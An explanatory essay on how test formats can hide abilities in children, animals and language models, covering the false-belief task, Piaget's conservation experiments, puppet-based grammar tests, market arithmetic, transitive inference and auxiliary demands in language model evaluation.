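# How test formats hide competence in children, animals and AI models, and how hidden abilities are elicited

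## What a test score shows about an ability

Psychologists and AI researchers cannot observe an ability directly, so they infer it from test scores. A child, animal or AI model may have the ability and still fail the test (a false negative), or lack it and pass (a false positive). Developmental psychologists have argued over both errors for decades, and much of that argument concerns one test, the false-belief task.

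The false-belief task checks whether someone understands that another person can believe something untrue. In the standard version, a child watches a short story about Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. Most four-year-olds answer correctly. Children under about four usually point to the box, where the marble is.

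Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, explain why the story needs a false belief. If Sally had seen the marble moved, a child could predict where she would search just by noticing where the marble is, without thinking about her mind. When her belief is false, it leads to a different prediction than the marble's real location does, so the child's answer shows which one the child used.

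A three-year-old who points to the box may not yet understand that a belief can differ from the facts, or may understand this but be unable to show it in this test. The second explanation is a serious possibility because the task is hard. The child has to follow two characters, realise that Sally could not have seen the switch, remember both the old place and the new one, and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should look. Bloom and German point out another difficulty, which no rewording removes. Beliefs are normally true, and people normally go where the thing they want is, so the child must override a rule of thumb that nearly always works.

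Experimenters guard against some of this with control questions, such as where the marble is now and where Sally put it. Three-year-olds mostly answer these correctly, so forgetting cannot explain much of their failure. But the control questions do not test whether children can override their own knowledge of where the marble is. Three-year-olds also fail a similar task that doesn't involve beliefs, in which someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to say what the photograph shows. Bloom and German conclude that three-year-olds may fail the false-belief task because of its general demands, because they lack the concept, or both.

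### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists often define competence as the internal knowledge behind an ability, and performance as the behaviour that an observer can see. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) credits this distinction to a 1965 book by the linguist Noam Chomsky. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or know the material but panic and perform badly.

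Describing competence as knowledge invites the objection that the distinction between competence and performance applies only to people, so Millière and Rathkopf restate it in terms that fit machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Someone has to decide which conditions count as ideal, and researchers still dispute whether competence exists apart from performance on particular tests.

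A task demand is anything a test-taker needs to pass besides the capacity being tested. Remembering where the marble started is a task demand if the experimenter is studying beliefs rather than memory. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the capacity its designers claim it measures (a "construct" is a capacity that psychologists can only infer). Elicitation means changing the test, the instructions or the help given so that an existing ability shows. Under-elicitation means testing in a way that fails to reveal part of an existing ability.

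Lowering a test's auxiliary demands, meaning what it requires besides the ability being measured, is different from making the test easier. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, illustrate the difference with arithmetic. Larger numbers make a test harder by requiring more arithmetic, whereas a word problem can keep the arithmetic the same and change the other demands. A child who can add 7 and 5 may fail a problem about a farmer who buys seven hens on Monday and five on Thursday, possibly because of the reading. Pictures and real-world objects also change the demands, and sometimes help because they are familiar. Hu and Frank therefore regard a test with fewer auxiliary demands as a purer measure, though not necessarily a more lenient one.

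They admit that their notion of a task demand is informal, and what counts as one depends largely on what the tester wants to measure. Reading is a task demand in a test of addition, but it is the ability being measured in a test of reading. Other cases are harder to settle, such as a dispute Millière and Rathkopf describe over letter puzzles like "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat the average person at these puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and took this as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which the models did poorly without software tools, and that counting is a separate skill from analogy. People also have to keep track of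 positions, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet as they go. More puzzles of the same kind would not end the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which skills are part of the ability and which are task demands.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how much task demands can take off a score. Suppose that 80% of a group of children understand false beliefs. To answer correctly, a child must also understand the question (a chance of 0.9), remember the story (0.8) and suppress the urge to point to the marble (0.6). If every breakdown leads to the wrong answer, the share of correct answers is

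0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 0.35

So a group in which 80% of the children have the ability scores about 35%. The same score could come from a group in which only 35% have the ability and nothing else lowers the score, or from one in which every child has it and the other three steps together succeed 35% of the time. An experimenter can't distinguish these groups from the score alone, but might be able to by changing the test. If a new version raised the chance of suppressing the wrong answer from 0.6 to 0.9, the group in which 80% have the ability would score about 52%, with no change in what the children understand. The group in which only 35% have it would still score 35%.

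Suppose that a child who lacks the ability, or who fails at any other step, guesses between the basket and the box. The 35% who get through every step still answer correctly, and half of the remaining 65% do so by luck. The score rises to about 67%, although the children's abilities haven't changed. With four containers, a guesser would be right only a quarter of the time, and the group would score about 51%. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* reports an experiment with four containers, in which five- and six-year-olds passed less often than children of that age usually do with two. Fewer lucky guesses may account for part of that drop, though two more containers also give a child more to keep track of.

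Multiplying the figures assumes that how a child does at one step is independent of how the same child does at the others. That is unlikely, since memory, language and self-control all improve with age. In the case where every breakdown gives the wrong answer, the score could be as high as 60%, the figure for the weakest step, if the same children tended to fail at everything. It would fall to 10% if no child failed at more than one step, because the failure rates of 20%, 10%, 20% and 40% would add up to 90%. The product is fine as an illustration, but a tester should not use it to correct a real score.

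### Scores at chance and below it

In a test with two options, guessing gives 50% on average. A group of children who score about 50% may be guessing, confused, or split between those who understand and those who do not. If a group scores far below 50%, something other than guessing is leading the children to the wrong answer, and they must have followed enough of the story to choose it consistently.

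Young children's answers on the false-belief task are mostly consistent rather than random. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) pooled the results of 178 studies in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*. At 30 months children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time, and at 44 months they were right half the time. They scored reliably below chance until about 41 months and reliably above it from 48. When experimenters repeated the task with new characters and objects, children gave the same kind of answer 84% of the time on average, which guessing is unlikely to produce. In *White matter maturation is associated with the emergence of Theory of Mind*, three-year-olds averaged 8% correct on a pair of false-belief tasks. Four-year-olds averaged 65%, which was not significantly different from guessing by the usual statistical standard.

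A score below chance still leaves the cause open. A child who assumes that people always look for things where they really are would score near zero, but so would a child who understands Sally's mistake but cannot resist pointing at the marble. Wellman and colleagues argue that young children lack the concept. They reason that if task demands were hiding it, less demanding versions of the task should help the youngest children most and lift them above chance. Several such versions did help, but by about the same amount at every age. Even when a statistical model combined the most helpful features, it predicted scores reliably above chance only for children of about 40 months and older. In their view, a change that raises a child's score from 10% to 50% removes whatever was misleading the child but provides no evidence of understanding.

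This is good evidence against the idea that some awkward feature of the standard story explains the whole failure. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the cause is a demand all the versions share. As Bloom and German point out, any task that involves reasoning about a false belief requires a child to override a reliable rule of thumb. The pooled studies could make this easier, but they could not remove the need for it.

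A child can also pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure. The false-belief task has only two containers, so a child who expects Sally to get it wrong will choose the basket, even with no idea what she believes. Some psychologists think that four- and five-year-olds pass this way, using a rule that people who do not see something do not know about it and will act wrongly. Their evidence comes from the true-belief version of the task, in which Sally watches the marble move, then usually goes out and comes back before the child is asked where she will look. Children under four tend to pass this version. From about four, when they start to pass the false-belief version, many begin to fail the true-belief one, predicting that Sally will look in the old place.

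Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, tested this explanation against the possibility that a question with such an obvious answer confuses children who have begun to wonder why adults ask things. They gave 165 children aged four to seven altered versions of the true-belief task. The children passed both the true-belief and false-belief tasks, even in conditions where the simple rule predicts failure. This supports the usual view that a four-year-old who passes the false-belief task understands false belief, but the standard task alone could not have established it.

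### Reading a score from a language model

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, raise the same difficulty. They produce text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given a stretch of text, a model calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities add up to 1. After "She stirred her coffee with a", a model might give "spoon" a probability of 0.6 and "small" 0.1, with the rest divided among thousands of other tokens. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, or takes the most likely one, and adds it to the text. The model then calculates new probabilities for the next token.

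A tester can grade the answer a language model writes or compare the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, and the two methods may give different results. Suppose that after a question, the correct answer has a probability of 0.2, a tempting wrong answer has 0.05, and an opening word such as "Well" has 0.4. Taking only the most likely token gives "Well", which doesn't answer the question, but comparing the two answers shows that the correct one is four times as probable as the wrong one.

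The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the phrase has a probability of 0.1. Researchers usually add logarithms instead of multiplying, which preserves the ranking and avoids very small numbers. Each extra token can only lower the product, so long answers tend to look less probable than short ones. Hu and Frank therefore averaged over tokens in a test where the options differed in length.

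Psychologists who study people use the distinction between competence and performance to question both passes and failures. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models use it almost entirely to discount good scores. To correct this, they describe three kinds of auxiliary factor, which are causes of failure other than a lack of the competence being tested.

Task demands affect models as well as children. When asked which of two sentences is grammatical (a metalinguistic prompt), a model may answer wrongly even though it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

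A test that requires an immediate answer limits how much computation a model can do first. The model may solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong if it writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering, because it does another round of computation for each new token.

Interference between mechanisms happens when a network has learned a sound general method but another process inside it spoils the result. Researchers saw this in networks they had trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2). The networks had already formed a general method, but memorised answers kept lowering their scores on new problems.

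Researchers found that last case by examining the network's internal workings, which Millière and Rathkopf consider the most direct way to learn whether an auxiliary factor caused a failure. They acknowledge that this method can produce false positives, because researchers can sometimes decode information that the network hardly uses.

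## When the question or the setting misleads

A test-taker can give a sensible answer to a different question from the one the tester meant, and be marked wrong. Repeating the test may not expose the misunderstanding, because a child who misreads a question once will probably misread it the same way again. Psychologists have argued about this most over a task devised by Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who held that children's thinking develops in stages.

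### Piaget's number task

The experimenter lines up two equally long rows of checkers, say ten red and ten blue, with each red one opposite a blue one. The experimenter asks whether the rows have the same number, and both five-year-olds and eight-year-olds usually say yes. While the child watches, the experimenter spreads out the red checkers and asks again. Gelman (1978), in *Cognitive Development*, reports that the younger children now usually say the longer row has more. Psychologists call the right answer conservation, because the number stays the same even though the row looks different. In other versions, the experimenter pours juice into a taller glass or bends one of two equal strings.

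Piaget concluded from this failure that young children lack a concept of number. According to *Measuring inhibitory control in children and adults*, he reasoned that preschool children judge by what they can see, here mainly the length of the row, and understand only at about six or seven that two quantities stay equal however they look.

Gelman objects that researchers treated a single task as *the* test of a capacity. She agrees that older children have something younger ones lack, but says the task alone can't show what it is.

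The younger children may have misread the question. In *The development of conservation of size* (1965), Braine and Shanks pointed out that "Which is bigger?" can mean either "Which looks bigger?" or "Which is really bigger?" They used illusions to make one object look bigger than another on one trial and smaller on the next. By about five, most children could distinguish real size from apparent size. A child of that age who fails a conservation task may therefore know the difference but have answered about how things look.

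Children may misread another of Piaget's tasks in the same way. An experimenter shows a child six roses and two daisies and asks whether there are more flowers or more roses. Young children say "more roses", which would be correct if the question were about roses and daisies. James McGarrigle, a Scottish psychologist, tested whether the wording mattered, using four toy cows, three black and one white, all lying on their sides. When he asked six-year-olds whether there were more black cows or more cows, 25% answered correctly. When he told them the cows were asleep and asked whether there were more black cows or more sleeping cows, 48% did. The comparison was the same in both questions, but the word "sleeping" drew attention to the whole group. About half the children still got it wrong, so the wording explains only some of the failures.

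Not knowing the word "more" doesn't explain most children's failures at conservation. Gelman reports that Holland and Palermo found it fairly easy to teach four- and five-year-olds to use "more" and "less" correctly, but success in that training was unrelated to success at conservation. A child who knows the word can still misunderstand what the experimenter wants to compare.

### Asking the same question twice

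In Piaget's procedure, the experimenter asks the same question before and after the change. The experimenter uses the first answer to establish that the child saw the rows as equal, and the second to find out whether the child still thinks so. But a child may take the repetition as a sign that the first answer was wrong. Baucal, Arcidiacono and Budjevac (2012), in *Is there an equal (amount of) juice?*, give the example of a parent who asks "Did you wash your hands?", hears "yes", and asks again. A child used to such exchanges may change a correct answer when the experimenter asks about the checkers a second time.

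Rose and Blank tested this in 1974 by leaving out the first question. Six-year-olds who heard the question only after the change made fewer errors than those who heard it twice. Samuel and Bryant repeated the comparison in 1984 with 252 children aged five to eight, using counters, clay and liquid. Each child had twelve trials. One group took the standard task, another heard only the second question, and a third saw only the final arrangement. According to a summary by ShortCutsTV (2011), a publisher of teaching materials, a single question was easier than the standard procedure for most ages and materials, and older children did better throughout.

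The third group, who saw only the final arrangement of the rows or glasses, made more errors than the children who watched the change and heard one question. The children who watched must therefore have been using what they knew from before the change. If a single question helped only because children ignored the change and judged the final arrangement, the two groups would have done equally well.

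But asking the question just once reduced errors only slightly. Five-year-olds averaged 8.5 errors in twelve trials on the standard task and 7.3 with one question. Eight-year-olds averaged 1.7 and 1.3. The difference between the age groups was much larger, at nearly seven errors on the standard task. The repeated question probably misleads some children who can conserve, but most of the five-year-olds' errors remained without it.

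Baucal and colleagues looked for the effect more directly in 104 Serbian schoolchildren with an average age of seven years and eight months. Every child took a standard task, in which the experimenter poured juice from one of two identical glasses into a taller, thinner one, and a version in which the third glass was identical to the first two. In the second version, nothing looked different after the pouring, so a child who went by appearances had no reason to change their answer, but 58 of the 104 children did.

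Eleven of those 58 children passed the standard task, though all of them should have failed it if a repeated question were enough to make a child abandon a correct answer. Baucal and colleagues suggest that the second question seems odder when nothing has visibly changed, so children look harder for a reason behind it. The other 46 children kept to their first answer when the glasses looked alike, but 28 of them still failed the standard task, which is hard to explain by repetition alone.

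The order of the tasks also mattered. Of the 54 children who did the standard task first, 24 changed their answer about the identical glasses, compared with 34 of the 50 who began with the identical glasses. Of those 34, 85% went on to fail the standard task, compared with 56% of the children in the same group who kept their answer. Among children who did the standard task first, the two results were unrelated. This suggests that a puzzling exchange early on can change how a child understands later ones.

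Some of the children may have changed their minds because they noticed a tiny difference in level, or thought there must be one, and not just because they were giving in to an adult. When Baucal and colleagues later asked pairs of children to discuss the tasks, one boy explained that the experimenter had poured a little more juice into one of the identical glasses. But the adult also influenced him in that conversation. He switched to saying that the amounts were equal after the experimenter responded to his partner's answer with only "mhm".

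### A change that looks accidental

In *Conservation Accidents* (1975), McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson kept both questions but changed who moved the objects. They tested 80 Edinburgh children, aged from four years and two months to six years and three months, in two conditions. In one, the experimenter deliberately rearranged a row of counters or moved a string. In the other, a "naughty" teddy bear escaped from its box and did the same thing while apparently trying to spoil the game. Every child took part in both conditions, and some trials began with equal rows or strings and others with unequal ones. The children gave the conserving answer 72% of the time after the bear's accident and 34% of the time after the deliberate change.

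JoVE, a journal that publishes filmed laboratory methods, describes a version of the procedure. The experimenter first introduces the bear as a troublemaker. After the child has judged the rows equal, the experimenter acts surprised, warns that the bear is about to spoil the game, and uses its paws to push one row together. The child puts the bear back in its box, and the experimenter asks the original question again. In JoVE's demonstration with 20 children aged four to six, children were right 62% of the time in the accidental condition and 12% in the deliberate condition. The sample is too small to estimate the gap reliably, but the difference is in the same direction as in the Edinburgh result.

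Because the experimenter asks the question twice in both conditions, repetition alone can't explain the difference. More likely, children use the adult's actions to work out what the adult is asking about. An adult who carefully lengthens a row and then asks about it seems to be interested in its length. After an accident, the adult has an obvious reason to ask about number again, since the bear may have ruined the game. *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task* notes that the structure of the task is the same in both conditions, and applies this explanation to false-belief tests, where a child's answer also depends on what the child thinks the conversation is for.

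A second accident produced an even larger difference. In 1979 Paul Light and colleagues had children of five and six prepare to play a game with pasta shells that required equal amounts in two identical beakers. In one condition the experimenter noticed a chipped rim on one beaker and tipped its shells into a beaker of another shape for safety. About 70% of the children said the amounts were still equal, compared with 5% when the experimenter poured the shells for no apparent reason.

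Dockrell, Campbell and Neilson repeated the teddy bear experiment in *Conservation Accidents Revisited* (1980), and again more children conserved when the change looked accidental. One worry was that the bear drew children's attention away from the counters. Another was that testers who know what result to hope for may influence the children. In *Early Number "Conservation" and Experimenter Expectancy* (1975), Hunt used twelve testers and 168 children to repeat an earlier experiment that appeared to show two-year-olds conserving number. He led half of the testers to expect that result and the other half not to. According to Gelman, the testers who expected two-year-olds to do well came closest to reproducing it. Someone working a teddy bear's paws has plenty of opportunity to influence a child in the same way.

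The most damaging reply to McGarrigle and Donaldson was that a child could score full marks on every one of their tasks, whether the rows began equal or unequal, by repeating the first answer. A child who was watching the bear and barely noticed what happened to the counters would do that, and would score the same as a child who understood that spreading out a row doesn't change its number.

Moore and Frye (1986), in *The Effect of Experimenter's Intention on the Child's Understanding of Conservation*, tested whether the bear's accident helps children to understand the question or distracts them from the change. On some trials only the layout of the objects changed. On others an object was added or taken away, so repeating the first answer was wrong. If the accident helps children to understand the question, they should do better on both kinds of trial. If it distracts them, they should do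 better when only the layout changes and worse when the number does. Moore and Frye found the second pattern, so some of the children who appeared to conserve after the accident had probably just failed to take account of what the bear did.

Roazzi and Bryant consider it virtually irrefutable that context has a huge effect on children's performance, even when two versions of a task make the same logical demands. The size of the effect is not in much doubt, but Moore and Frye's result challenges the claim that the demands are the same, at least in the bear task. The standard version requires a child to see a change and judge it irrelevant, whereas a child can pass the accidental version without considering the change at all.

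Gelman's experiments avoid this problem. In her "magic" studies, children between two and a half and five learned that a plate with a certain number of toys, such as three mice, was the "winner" and a plate with a different number was the "loser". The experimenter then secretly altered the winning plate. When the toys were further apart or a different colour, the children noticed but said the number was the same. When a toy was missing, they said someone must have taken it. Repeating an earlier answer could not have produced both responses, so these results are better evidence of early understanding than those from the bear's accident.

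These results are also evidence of a narrower ability than the one Piaget was testing. Gelman reports that young children reason this way only about small sets, of roughly two to five objects, and that they seem to need to count a set before they can reason about it. An older child can look at two rows of ten checkers, see that each checker has a partner, and know without counting that spreading out one row doesn't change the number. Piaget's task therefore conceals some of what a five-year-old understands about number, but a clearer question would not give that child an eight-year-old's understanding.

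### Letting the child correct a puppet

Linguists who study how children learn grammar ran into the same problem. Their tests usually present a sentence in a situation where nobody would have a reason to say it, and a child may respond to that oddity rather than to the grammar.

Stephen Crain and Rosalind Thornton developed the truth-value judgment task, which gives the child a reason to judge a sentence. One experimenter acts out a short story with toys. A second experimenter works a puppet, which watches beside the child and then tries to describe what happened. The child tells the puppet whether it was right and, if not, what really happened. Correcting a puppet is more natural for a four-year-old than answering an adult who plainly knows the answer. The child doesn't have to produce the sentence, act it out or explain any rule of grammar.

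Crain and Thornton require that the event in the puppet's sentence be a real possibility at some point in the story, even if things turn out differently. If the puppet is going to say that every skier drank cider, the story should include a moment when one of them might choose another drink. The sentence is then about something that was in doubt, and a child can see why someone might deny it.

Crain, Thornton and colleagues used this method in 1996 to re-examine a well-known error. Young children see a picture of three boys each riding an elephant, and a fourth elephant with no rider. When an experimenter asks whether every boy is riding an elephant, many say no and point to the spare elephant. Some linguists inferred that these children understand "every" differently from adults. Crain and colleagues thought the picture caused the error, because nothing in it suggests that a boy might have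 done anything else, so the child looks for another reason for the question and settles on the spare elephant. When they told stories that made another outcome possible, most of the children answered as adults would.

Sugisaki and Isobe's *Quantification without Qualification without Plausible Dissent* (2001) found that children also made fewer errors when the pictures had several spare objects instead of one, even without a story that put the outcome in doubt. A single spare elephant may simply attract attention. Both results count against the idea that the children have the wrong meaning for "every", since a fixed meaning should produce the same error in all of these versions. But they don't show whether the original picture misleads children about the purpose of the question or just draws their eyes to the wrong animal.

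Puppets also bring a risk of false positives, because young children tend to agree when they are unsure. Crain and Thornton therefore make "no" the answer that shows knowledge of the grammatical rule. For example, in the sentence "He ate the hamburger when the Smurf was inside the fence", "he" cannot refer to the Smurf. The experimenter tells a story in which the Smurf did eat the hamburger inside the fence but the other character did not, and the puppet then says the sentence. A child who lacks the rule can take "he" to be the Smurf and agree, and a confused child who agrees with everything will agree too. Children get credit only if they disagree and can say why the puppet was wrong.

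### A quiet boy in Harlem

In the 1960s several American psychologists and educators claimed that poor black children arrived at school with hardly any language, based partly on how little these children said in interviews. The linguist William Labov argued in *The Logic of Nonstandard English* (1969) that the interviews themselves made the children say little. When a child is alone with an unfamiliar adult who holds up a toy and tells the child to say everything about it, the child has good reason to keep quiet, because any answer could turn out to be a mistake.

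Labov's best-known case is Leon, an eight-year-old from Harlem. The interviewer, Clarence Robins, was a black man who had grown up in Harlem, and he asked about television and street fights. Leon still replied with single words or said nothing. So Robins changed the setting. He brought a bag of potato chips and Leon's best friend, Gregory. Robins sat on the floor with the boys and used taboo words to show that they could say what they liked. Leon and Gregory were soon interrupting each other to speak.

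The second conversation shows that Leon could talk fluently, so anyone who took his earlier silence as evidence that he couldn't was wrong. Because Robins changed the company, the food, the seating and the topics together, we can't tell what made the difference. Sharing a background with the interviewer was evidently not enough, since Robins conducted both interviews. One boy's case also can't show how many other children's scores were too low for the same reason.

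### Arithmetic in markets and schools

*Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools* (1985), by Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann, describes a study of five street vendors aged nine to fifteen in Recife, Brazil. The researchers first posed as customers, asking the price of several coconuts or how much change they should get. The children answered 98% of the 63 questions correctly. Later the researchers gave each child a formal test with the same kinds of calculation. The children solved 74% of the word problems and 37% of the problems that consisted only of numbers. Since the formal test came second, practice should have raised its scores.

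When a customer wanted four coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each, one vendor started from the price of three, 105, and worked up to 140. On paper, he calculated 35 × 4 as 200. He multiplied 5 by 4 to get 20, wrote down the 0 and carried the 2. He then added the 2 to the 3 and multiplied the sum by 4, which gave him 20. He should have multiplied the 3 by 4 before adding the 2, which gives 14. He had not mastered the written method, and he didn't check its result with the method he used for the sale.

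The written test was therefore misleading about whether the boy could work out four times 35, but accurate about his written multiplication. The Brazilian study included only five children, so it could not show how common such gaps are, or whether children who do well at school have the opposite gap.

In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (*Nature*, 2025), Banerjee and colleagues examined both questions on a much larger scale, with 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. A child who sells 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilo and 1.4 kilos of onions at 15 has to work out that the customer owes 16 + 21 = 37 rupees and should get 163 back from a 200-rupee note. Nearly all the children handled their sales correctly, usually in their heads, but they could not solve equally hard or easier problems in the abstract form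 that schools use.

The researchers checked whether the children's success came from memorising prices, getting help from other people, feeling less stress in a familiar setting, or having money at stake, and none of these explained it. The children could also solve imaginary market problems and spoken problems about concrete things, so their skill was not confined to their own stall and goods.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested 471 children from nearby schools who had no experience of selling. These children did better than the working children on simple abstract problems, but only 1% could solve a market problem that more than a third of the working children got right. They relied on slow written calculations and had trouble combining operations. The children were not randomly assigned to markets or schools, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, neither group was simply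 better at arithmetic, since each did better on a different kind of problem.

The market children's results fit better with two partly separate arithmetic skills than with one general ability hidden by unfamiliar formats. Children learn the two skills in different places and do not automatically combine them. If there were only one ability, removing the obstacles of stress, incentives and memory should have brought the market children's scores closer together, but it did not. Their arithmetic is "hidden competence" in the sense that they can add, multiply and subtract quantities, even though a school test would lead a teacher to deny it. This does not mean that they already know school mathematics and need only a friendlier question. The same caution applies to the schoolchildren. A pupil who can multiply and subtract on paper has most of the parts of a market calculation, but choosing the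 operations, putting them in order and finishing before the customer leaves is a further skill that most of these pupils had not learned.

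## Memory, self-control and the work of answering

A child can understand a question as the tester meant it and still get it wrong. To answer correctly, the child has to keep the facts in mind, hold back any tempting reply and put together the right one, usually within a few seconds. Psychologists have tried to reduce each of these demands to see whether children then show the ability at an age when they normally fail the test.

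### Remembering the premises

Someone who hears that Alice is taller than Betty, and that Betty is taller than Carol, can work out that Alice is taller than Carol. This is a transitive inference, and the two facts it starts from are its premises. Piaget believed that children could not make such inferences until about seven. But a child who has forgotten one of the premises may fail however well they reason. Chapman and Lindenberger (1992) point out that most early research concentrated on children's grasp of logic, and that researchers only later studied whether children remembered the premises.

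Bryant and Trabasso (1971), in *Transitive Inferences and Memory in Young Children*, drilled children on the premises before asking for any inference. The premises compared rods of five lengths, from A, the longest, to E, the shortest. The children learned that A is longer than B, B than C, C than D, and D than E.

*Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* explains why three rods would not be enough. With three, A is the longer rod whenever the child sees it and C is always the shorter, so a child could call A longer than C just by thinking of A as "the long one", without using B. The two end rods in a series of five have the same problem, so the critical question was about B and D, which the children had never compared. Each had been the longer rod in one pair and the shorter in another, so a label like "the long one" doesn't help. The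 child has to know that B is longer than C and that C is longer than D.

Bryant and Trabasso reported success in children as young as four, about three years earlier than Piaget's theory predicted. Later experimenters, including Trabasso, found this hard to reproduce with children of about that age.

The result is also hard to compare with Piaget's, because Bryant's laboratory changed the number of items and the training together. *Towards a resolution of some outstanding issues in transitive research* points out that the laboratory never gave children the three-item task and made sure they remembered its two premises. When 121 seven-year-olds took either an untrained task with three items or a heavily trained one with five, those with three items did better. The two tasks therefore differ in more than the help children get with remembering the premises. The extra items give a child more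 to remember, and the three-item version can be easier for the wrong reason, since a child can pass it using labels alone.

Another difficulty is that a child who practises the four pairs for long enough may come to the test with the whole row in mind. The child can then read the answer off the row, much as an adult knows that Tuesday comes before Thursday without deducing it from Wednesday. If the experimenter teaches the pairs in order of length, the child could even learn the row as a list. One answer is that fitting four separate pairs into one row already takes an inference, which the child makes during training instead of at the test.

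Monkeys and pigeons also pass trained tests of this kind. Allen, in *Transitive Inference*, lists an explanation called value transfer theory, which requires neither an inference nor a row. In training, an animal gets a reward for choosing A over B, B over C, and so on. In this theory, some of each item's appeal transfers to the item shown with it. B appears with A, which always brings a reward, while D appears with E, which never does, so the animal comes to prefer B to D. A child who hears "well done" for picking the longer rod might acquire a similar preference.

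Memory matters to some degree. In later experiments with schoolchildren, the best predictor of a child's answer about B and D was how well the child remembered the C-D pair. But a child who reads positions off a remembered row would also go wrong after forgetting part of it. The drilling is good evidence that forgetting can make children fail, but much weaker evidence that four-year-olds can reason from one premise to the next.

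### Three processes in one question

Forgetting explains less of the failure on the false-belief task, because three-year-olds mostly pass the control questions. Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon (2016), in *Two-and-a-half-year-olds succeed at a traditional false-belief task*, looked instead at everything the child has to do at once. During the story, the child has to keep track of Sally's false belief. When the experimenter asks where Sally will look, the child has to interpret the question, hold it in mind and form an answer, which Setoh and colleagues call response generation. The question also brings to mind the marble's real location, and the child needs inhibitory control to suppress the urge to point there.

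According to the processing-demands account, a child who understands false beliefs can still fail a false-belief test. The child may be too weak at one process the test requires, such as inhibitory control, or may manage each process alone but not all of them together.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a toddler has 10 units of effort and can put at most 4 of them into suppressing an answer. Following the belief takes 3 units, forming an answer takes 4, and suppressing the marble's real location takes 5. The total is 12, which is too much, so the toddler points to the marble. If Anne takes the marble away altogether, the urge is weaker and suppressing it takes only 4 units. The total is still 11, so the toddler guesses. Practice in answering might reduce the effort of forming an answer to 2 units, which brings the total down to 9, and the toddler passes. The same practice would not help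 if the marble were still in the other container. The total would be 10, which is within the overall limit, but suppressing the real location would still take 5 units, one more than the toddler can manage.

In earlier experiments that took the object away, children aged three and a half to four often passed, but younger children only improved from below chance to chance. In *Discrimination of False Response from Object Reality in False Belief Test*, Süngü and Alıcı (2025) gave several versions of the test to 150 children aged three to six. Correct answers were again significantly more common when the object was physically gone.

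The younger children's chance scores were a problem for the processing-demands account. If only the temptation had hidden their understanding, they should have passed once it was weaker. Setoh and colleagues thought toddlers might still be guessing because the remaining demands were too much for them, and that reducing those demands further would test this.

### Two practice questions

They used a picture book to test toddlers aged about two and a half. In the story, Emma finds an apple in one of two containers, a covered bowl or a lidded box. She moves it to the other container and goes out to play with her ball. While she is out, her brother Ethan finds the apple and takes it away. Emma then comes back for it. The toddler sees pictures of the bowl and the box, and the experimenter asks where Emma will look.

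Earlier in the story, the experimenter had asked two practice questions. The toddler saw an apple beside a banana and heard "Where is Emma's apple?", and later saw a frisbee beside a ball and heard "Where is Emma's ball?" Toddlers can answer these by recognising an apple and a ball, so the questions were unlikely to teach them that Emma was mistaken. But they gave toddlers practice in understanding a "where" question, and in choosing between two pictures and pointing to one. Because a page with two pictures always came with a question, toddlers could also learn to expect one. Baillargeon told Medical Xpress (2016) that the question surprises children less after some practice.

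Setoh and colleagues then varied the practice and what happened to the apple:

| Experiment | Practice | Where the apple is at the test | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two questions, each with two pictures | Gone | 25 of 32 (78%) |
| 2 | Two questions, each with one picture | Gone | 19 of 32 (59%) |
| 3 | One question | Gone | 19 of 32 (59%) |
| Follow-up to 3 | No questions | Gone | 9 of 16 (56%) |
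| 4 | Two questions, each with two pictures | In the other container | 7 of 32 (22%) |

In Experiment 1, 12 of the 16 older toddlers (about 33 months) and 13 of the 16 younger ones (about 30 months) chose correctly. Guessing would produce 25 or more correct answers out of 32 only about once in a thousand tries. When the practice pages showed a single picture, 13 of the 16 older toddlers chose correctly, but only 6 of the 16 younger ones did. Setoh and colleagues conclude that the younger toddlers needed practice that matched the test more closely. Experiments 3 and 4 included only toddlers of about 33 months.

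Some of these comparisons are much more convincing than others. Experiments 1 and 4 had the same practice, and changing what happened to the apple lowered the score from 78% to 22%. For the younger toddlers, the fall from 13 to 6 with single pictures is also too large to be luck. But the claim that older toddlers need two practice questions depends partly on comparing 12 of 16 in Experiment 1 with 10 of 16 among those who had one question and the same pairs of pictures. Only the first result is better than guessing by the usual statistical standard, but the two differ by just two children.

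The scores also leave out 29 toddlers, 24 of whom did not point to anything, either in practice or at the test. Excluding them was reasonable, since an experiment on practice in answering needs children who answer, but it means that the 78% describes only toddlers who were willing and able to respond. The toddlers who did not point may be the ones for whom the question was too demanding.

### The last place the apple was

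Rubio-Fernández, Jara-Ettinger and Gibson (2017), in *Can processing demands explain toddlers' performance in false-belief tasks?*, argue that Experiment 4 counts against the account it was meant to support. If forming an answer and suppressing the wrong one both make the task harder for toddlers, then easing either demand should help. Yet toddlers who had practised still scored below chance, as toddlers normally do without practice. The critics also object that Setoh and colleagues could have cited either result as support, because higher scores in Experiment 4 would have suggested that practice matters.

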